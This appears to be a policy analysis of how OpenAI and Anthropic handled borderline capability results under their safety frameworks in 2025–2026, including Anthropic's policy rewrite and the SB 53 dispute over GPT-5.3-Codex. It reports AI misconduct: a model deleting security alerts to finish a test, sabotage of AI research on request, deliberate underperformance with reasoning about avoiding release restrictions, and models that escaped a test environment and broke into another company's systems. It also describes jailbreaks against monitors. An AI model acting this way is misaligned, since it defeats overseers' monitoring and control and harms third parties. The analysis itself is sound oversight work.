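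For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described largely the same approach to safeguards. Later models improved on the tests, but the results did not settle whether they had reached the High threshold. In SecureBio's April 2026 testing, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any of the human experts. But OpenAI also published findings from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which saw no broad increase over GPT-5 in biological abilities relevant to national security. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model gave experts meaningful help, though it still needed human judgment. The last two findings are about help to experts, not the help to novices that the High threshold covers.

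OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the indicative thresholds for four tests of High capability. In the last column, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper limit.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
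| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, the third only because of the adjustment. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra was therefore right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered. If it had done equally well on the 16 it refused, it would have passed without the adjustment, so the adjustment seems reasonable. Running the test on a helpful-only model, as OpenAI did for its tests of Critical capability, would have removed the need to guess.

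OpenAI wrote in its summary that it had determined that Astra "reaches" High in biology, but in the detailed section it concluded from the test results that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". The second wording fits the evidence better, particularly since OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. Nearly fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had neither clearly confirmed the biology rating nor withdrawn it.

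The published thresholds also support the complaint about o3. It scored 42.0% on the virology test, well above the 31% that OpenAI now treats as a warning. On the hands-on test, OpenAI uses the experts' combined score of 80% as the threshold, but on the other three it uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. By that measure, the hands-on threshold would be 63%, and every model in the July 2025 comparison, including o3, would have passed it. This doesn't prove that o3 was dangerous, since all four are written tests. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra, but it hasn't said what result would lift the rating.

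## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the 2026 rewrite of its policy

Anthropic's policy also covered the danger from models that can do AI research, which filters on weapons questions do not reduce. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for this danger, but admitted that this was getting hard to establish. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, dropping the requirement to treat a model as over a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was below.

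### The AI R&D-4 threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because models that speed up AI development could bring advances faster than the company could test for them. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, which Anthropic took to mean fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

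Anthropic's main worry at AI R&D-4 was sabotage. A model that does much of a company's research might pursue goals its developers never intended, and would have chances to tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic therefore promised an "affirmative case" for any model past the threshold, identifying the most pressing risks of this kind and explaining how the company had reduced them. The threshold also required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had been using since Claude Opus 4.

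Caution was therefore much less burdensome here than with weapons. If Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had reached AI R&D-4, it could write the document anyway, which would take some staff time but wouldn't block anyone's questions. The company had already practised by writing a pilot report on the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic concluded that the risk of those models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed the pilot independently.

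### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic cleared Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 using automated tests and a survey of its own staff. An automated test can measure whether a model completes a research task, but an entry-level researcher also has to work out which tasks are worth doing and notice when a project is going wrong. The staff could judge these abilities better than a test could, since they worked with the models every day. But they were also judging a product their employer wanted to release, and reasonable people could disagree about how much help a model can get and still count as doing the whole job.

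Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had said much the same about Opus 4.5. When it launched that model, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February.

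Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still did most of what it would have had to do if the model had been above it. The policy then in force required Anthropic either to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic's February statement claimed only that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Because Anthropic found it hard to rule the threshold out, it hadn't shown that the model was far enough below it. On a strict reading of the policy, Anthropic was therefore required to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and it should have said so.

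Anthropic came close to meeting the duty in substance. A sabotage risk report covers much the same ground as an affirmative case, and the required security was already in place. METR (2026), an outside organization, received an unredacted copy of the report and reviewed the 11 February version, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

The promise still had two gaps. It covered only models clearly better than Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had already found it difficult to show that Opus 4.5 itself was below the threshold. And because the report was voluntary, Anthropic could decide which models needed one and what it had to contain. The company had applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while saying openly that it couldn't rule out the need for them. For Opus 4.6, it decided in its own favour on evidence it called subjective, and offered the report as a precaution. This approach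 is weaker, though the practical difference for this model was probably small.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. In explaining the change, it said that its thresholds had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies could provide stronger evidence, but the company has stronger models by the time they finish.

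Anthropic's example of a longer study was the eight-week wet-lab trial, in which 153 novices did real laboratory work. Its result was also borderline, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks.

The delay was just as damaging, because the participants used models from the middle of 2025 and finished in August, six months before version 3.0 came out. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic had once estimated, effective compute would increase almost sixfold in six months, as much as the entire safety buffer in its first policy. Even a clear finding of no uplift would have been weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe.

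If good evidence of safety always arrives one or two models late, a developer that bears the burden of proof can never rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic could tolerate this at the lower weapons threshold because it had already built the required safeguards. The higher thresholds would have been much harder. Anthropic believes that developers at those thresholds would probably need something like Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights even from state-level attackers, and it wasn't willing to promise that on its own. Under the old rule, Anthropic might have had to stop if it couldn't show that a model was safely below one of those thresholds.

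### What an uncertain result triggers now

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own commitments, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet this standard if others don't. It no longer lists specific safeguards for future capability levels. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report describing the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

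In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed the words "sufficiently far" and the duty to act as though a model had crossed a threshold. It had not restored either by December 2026, when the current policy was still version 3.4, from July. A borderline result now has different consequences for different dangers.

It changes nothing for the lower weapons threshold, because Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in any case. This promise is stricter than a precautionary default, since the company can't drop the safeguards by proving that a particular model is harmless.

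A model reaches Anthropic's sabotage threshold if it has enough access and ability that it is "plausible" it could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Nobody has to show that the model could actually do so, so a result that leaves the question open counts as crossing the threshold. However, Anthropic then firmly commits only to describing in its Risk Reports the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk.

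For AI research, the burden of proof is now on showing that the threshold has been met. It is met if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so an uncertain result triggers nothing. A positive finding can trigger a mandatory outside review, but only if Anthropic has also removed so much from the public Risk Report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay development in some circumstances. The promise applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a model past the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Doubt again favours the company, because evidence about what a rival will soon build is rarely clear, and the promise doesn't apply when it is unclear.

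A borderline result can still lead to disclosure, because Anthropic has to state in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and what evidence it relied on. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These rules help outsiders argue with a decision, but none of them determines what the decision should be when the evidence is unclear.

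### A threshold that kept changing

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4. Anthropic replaced the two AI R&D levels with a single one, based on the old definition of AI R&D-5, and no longer committed itself to an affirmative case, they explain. The change came fourteen days after Anthropic had told the public that AI R&D-4 was difficult to rule out. Anthropic then reworded the new threshold twice.

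| Version | What meets the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | AI R&D-4: a model fully automates an entry-level researcher's work. AI R&D-5: it dramatically accelerates effective scaling. |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI abilities overall, not of researchers' productivity. |
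| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. |

Doubling the rate of progress is very different from doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily achieve that, because they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

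Version 3.4 also requires the doubling to show up in the overall pace of progress. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose that chip shortages would have cut annual progress from ninefold to threefold, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since each year brings two threefold gains instead of one. The threshold still isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that in such a case the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's help, so there would be no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

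That is a reasonable way to define the start of runaway self-improvement, which is what Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture. But the old AI R&D-4 threshold provided an earlier warning, when a model could do a junior employee's job, well before models could replace the entire research staff. The sabotage threshold covers part of that gap. Anthropic says in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it hasn't added any.

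### Claude Opus 5 and the two weapons thresholds

Version 3 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of the few specialists in the world who know how to design and deploy new kinds.

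Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows how Anthropic now applies them. In the model's system card, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones, such as Sonnet 4.6, that Anthropic had already "conservatively" treated that way. The usual ASL-3 protections therefore apply.

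Under this reasoning, once one model gets the cautious treatment, every stronger model gets it too. In 2025 Anthropic used a similar comparison to reach the opposite result, when it cleared Claude Sonnet 4 because it was only slightly better than a model the company had already cleared. Anthropic adds that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it, and the company may discuss the question in less detail. That saves effort, but the public may never learn whether the models reached CB-1.

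The precaution depends on the safeguards working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these protections, until April 2026. Contractors are presumably less likely than anonymous users to be looking for a weapon, but the classifiers were the main defence Anthropic offered for releasing models it couldn't clear. The gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August Risk Report, which is a point in favour of the new reports.

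Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model that it had also found to be below the threshold. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. As with earlier comparisons, the weakness is that the Mythos 5 finding was itself a close call. Anthropic described it as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

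Such judgments depended a good deal on the wording of the threshold. In February, Anthropic defined the higher level as the ability to "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In May, it changed the test to whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, and widened the range of weapons to include those that could do about as much harm as COVID-19. A model that significantly helps strong teams but can't replace the specialist might therefore meet the first definition but not the second. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is close to that, but Anthropic didn't say how destructive the weapons in question would be, so the description doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have met the February definition.

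Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it, which may be true. Replacing a scarce specialist is more specific than "significant help", and testers can design studies around it. But the company changed the definition while its models were approaching the threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the new definition was better or because it was more convenient.

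Test development is also lagging behind the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the same finding for a later model. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design exercise, which Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic also ran studies with human participants for Mythos 5.1, a slow kind of evidence that it had said tends to arrive too late.

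### Meeting the research threshold on a forecast

The first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this. That was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high. Under version 3, Anthropic could correct the report and carry on, whereas a failed argument for safety would have had consequences under a rule that put the burden of proof on the company.

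By August, the margin had narrowed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. The company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. METR then reviewed the August report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

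Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based its decision on how fast it was advancing as a whole and on the models it expected to build, not on anything its existing models had done. The day before the announcement, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model and the announcement is about the direction of the company's research. Version 3.4 allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

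Anthropic resolved this borderline case on the side of caution, though no written rule required it to. The decision is also some evidence for the company's complaint that its old policy had given it a motive to find its models below the thresholds. Anthropic declared the new threshold met before it had proof, at a time when doing so no longer required it to stop. It now has to pursue a list of projects, including unusually ambitious security research and the logging and analysis of all critical AI development work. The same facts also fit a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic made the declaration readily because it required so little of the company.

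### Broken promises or honest ones

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking important promises that people had relied on. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the old version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections reached a threshold first or was about to. But Mowshowitz saw a large difference between an exception for emergencies and a policy under which Anthropic may reach dangerous levels first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Some had cited the policy in reply to people who doubted Anthropic would ever pause.

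Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, anticipated the anger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", though the policy had always said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments years ahead, so a company that makes them will end up with some bad ones. Because there was little political will to slow AI down, Karnofsky also feared that overreaching could do harm.

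Williams and Freund, of GovAI, were rather negative about the new policy at first but later viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind when a pause was required. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

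Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promises later. Habryka went further, saying that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but he thought people who break promises should still be held accountable. The two sides therefore disagree more about how far to trust Anthropic's next policy than about whether it should have kept the old one.

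Critics also suspected that Anthropic dropped its commitments just as they began to constrain it, and the timing of AI R&D-4 fits that suspicion. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025, more than a year before the rewrite and before the company had used ASL-3 at all. So Anthropic probably didn't invent the new approach to avoid a verdict on Opus 4.6. The early discussion is a problem in another way, because the public was still reading the old promises during that year. Thomas accepted that Anthropic and many of its staff, Thomas included, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they should have.

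The argument about competition is a good defence of dropping the promise to pause, but a much poorer one of dropping the rule for borderline results, which doesn't have to involve a pause. Writing an affirmative case for a model near AI R&D-4 wouldn't have put Anthropic behind its rivals, and the company was already writing something very similar. It could have kept the burden of proof in the commitments it makes regardless of what rivals do. For example, it could have promised an outside review whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had met the AI research threshold. METR's reviews show that such a promise was practical.

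Without such a rule, there may be no point at which anyone has to act. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without setting off an alarm. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would also act if a model was plainly dangerous but technically below it. If that is right, the public relies on Anthropic's judgment for protection, and the thresholds mostly help the company explain that judgment afterwards.

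Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about this if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that did the company real harm. In November 2026, Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced a step in that direction, a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers now needed to slow down enough to get through safely. The delay was hardly an extended pause, and no threshold in the policy required it.

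## GPT-5.3-Codex: what a precautionary rating obliges a developer to do

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long programming jobs, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but says the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High in biology on much the same grounds. But a High rating in cybersecurity, unlike one in biology, also requires the developer to guard against the model itself acting against the developer's wishes. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of neglecting this requirement and so breaking a California law that obliges developers to follow their own frameworks.

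### Two months' notice

OpenAI had expected to reach the threshold soon. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, reports its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises like those Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, so it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

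This promise was about preparation, and OpenAI didn't take it to mean that every new model would be rated High. It rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High, even though its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the model as very capable in cybersecurity.

The December plan included training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, hiring outside experts to attack the safeguards, giving vetted defenders fuller access, and protecting against theft. It included no measures aimed at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers never intended.

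### Tests that could not confirm the rating

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched a test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

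The clearest improvement was in attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though one success in 16 tries was enough to count a scenario as complete. In one scenario the model set off too many alarms and was locked out. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. When OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario.

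The other two tests showed little change. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications and which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90% and its predecessor scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The main evidence for changing the rating was therefore the simulated network results.

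Those networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and they had fewer distractions than a real network. OpenAI concluded that doing very well on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so the tests could rule out High, but passing them left the question open.

Outside testers provided some of the missing evidence, and it was mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model completed none of them. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software, and saw it still making progress after tens of hours of work.

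A precautionary rating was reasonable given such mixed evidence. However, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", without saying that the rating was precautionary.

### The duties at High

At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against three dangers. It also calls for the company to help improve cyberdefence, which OpenAI did partly by offering its security tools free to some open-source projects.

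| Danger | What the framework requires | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safeguards at the High standard before outside release | Refusal training, automated monitoring, action against accounts, identity checks for frequent high-risk users |
| Theft | Security controls at the High standard | Access controls, hardened systems, limits on outgoing data, monitoring |
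| Misaligned action | Safeguards at the High standard for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that reviews the model's actions afterwards |

OpenAI described its misuse safeguards in the most detail, including their weaknesses. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it was supposed to catch, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were acceptable. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that worked on 78% of its test requests with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still judged the risk low enough for release, because anyone who got past the monitor could be caught later through their account.

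The section on theft is a single paragraph, as general as OpenAI's account for ChatGPT agent. It refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI apparently reused the text from the year before.

OpenAI conceded that its protection against misaligned action was incomplete. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring worked after the fact, so it couldn't stop harm in progress. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the company has to show that its protections are good enough. OpenAI did think the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

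### Does a precautionary rating carry every duty?

The framework's requirements apply only to models that have reached a threshold, so OpenAI could have argued that none applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that any measures it added were voluntary.

OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and "activating the associated safeguards". It defended the missing protections by saying that even a confirmed High model wouldn't need them unless it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a full cyberattack without human direction. Neither side in the dispute claimed that a precautionary rating carries lighter duties than a confirmed one.

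Under the expected-cost rule, each safeguard has its own break-even probability, so a 20% chance that a model is dangerous might justify a cheap filter but not an expensive security programme. A developer could therefore reasonably apply some safeguards and leave out others. But it would have to say which ones it was leaving out, because if it says only that it is treating the model as High, it suggests that it is applying them all.

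### The disputed wording

The dispute was about two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the column describing the risk, OpenAI writes that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its control of every other danger. OpenAI said it had meant the condition about long-range autonomy to apply to the safeguards too. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions.

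The ambiguity was already apparent ten months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it after the fact. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The critique favored the stricter rule, so it had no reason to read the framework in OpenAI's favor.

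Even so, the stricter reading fits the document better. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several ways to meet the misalignment standard, and one is to show through testing that the model can't act autonomously. If the duty arose only for models with long-range autonomy, no developer could meet it this way. The appendix is only illustrative, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy.

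OpenAI would have found that difficult. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. It also wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy.

OpenAI applied a different standard to autonomy than to cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it hadn't found evidence that the model had the autonomy capability. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it would probably have been required to apply those safeguards, even on its own reading of the framework.

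Some of the evidence in the system card also points towards more autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the government testers had watched the model make progress for tens of hours. Neither finding meets the framework's definition, which requires a model to manage a whole attack alone, including deceiving people where necessary. But both make it harder to treat the question as settled.

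Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and beat human experts, though the tasks were short and the model didn't have to hide what it was doing. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended partly on that inability. Apollo also found little covert deception, though in some cases the model deliberately did badly on a test and reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

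### The complaint under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making misleading statements about whether they comply. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks on its own. It said that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

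OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy on the company's substitute tests, and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July and mentioned no ruling or fine.

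In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side of the case and complains more broadly that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. Gallagher also considers the law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion.

The law may also discourage precautionary ratings, because a company that expects a cautious rating to create legal duties has a reason not to give one. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, as it did GPT-5.2-Codex, it would have avoided the argument about safeguards. Critics could still have attacked the rating, but the framework leaves ratings to OpenAI's judgment, which is much harder to challenge than a missing safeguard.

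A developer could also put less into the document that the law makes binding. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did this shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, by publishing a separate and much less detailed compliance framework that attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A precautionary rating under Anthropic's voluntary policy would then create no duty under SB 53.

### How OpenAI rated the next models

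OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same precautionary rating in March, for the same reason. It was the company's first general-purpose model with the High safeguards for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version that OpenAI placed below High.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Simulated networks | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 53% | No |
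| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 73% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | Not reported | No |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking had passed every canary threshold, but it scored slightly lower on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had cleared because it lacked consistency. Unless the threshold changed, GPT-5.2-Codex must also have passed CVE-Bench and failed another test, presumably the simulated networks. OpenAI didn't say which test GPT-5.4 mini had failed.

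GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on Irregular's multi-stage attacks, solving 5 of 11, although its average success rate was only 11%. OpenAI again left out the misalignment safeguards because it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy. Its argument was somewhat better this time, because its monitoring of internal use had shown that similar models struggled to stay coherent and keep to a goal.

OpenAI used the same card to reverse an earlier precaution in biology. It had treated GPT-5 as High since August 2025, but now concluded that the model had never reached the threshold. GPT-5.4 mini was about as capable as GPT-5 in biology, so OpenAI rated the smaller model below High too. It kept the High rating for its stronger models.

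OpenAI based this on the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which it called "compelling evidence". But the trial's pooled estimate was that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That result is still borderline, and here OpenAI chose the lower rating. It accepted that novices might do better under more favourable conditions, but said this wasn't the relevant standard. Under its own framework, however, testers should approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model.

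OpenAI continued to give models High ratings in cybersecurity. In May it extended them to its faster Instant models, starting with GPT-5.5 Instant (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). It also treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High, according to their system card.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI could no longer rely on its models' lack of long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. By August, it was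 preparing another version of its framework (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

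## GPT-6 Astra: from a level that could not be ruled out to a confirmed one

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February but had never rated one Critical in any risk category. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI resolved this uncertainty in less than four weeks, whereas in biology it had treated its strongest models as High for more than a year without settling whether they were.

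### A threshold that applies before release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to build, with tools but no human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one deliberately made difficult to attack. The second is to devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

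A High rating mostly limits how OpenAI releases a model, so the company can keep training and testing it while building filters for the public version. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

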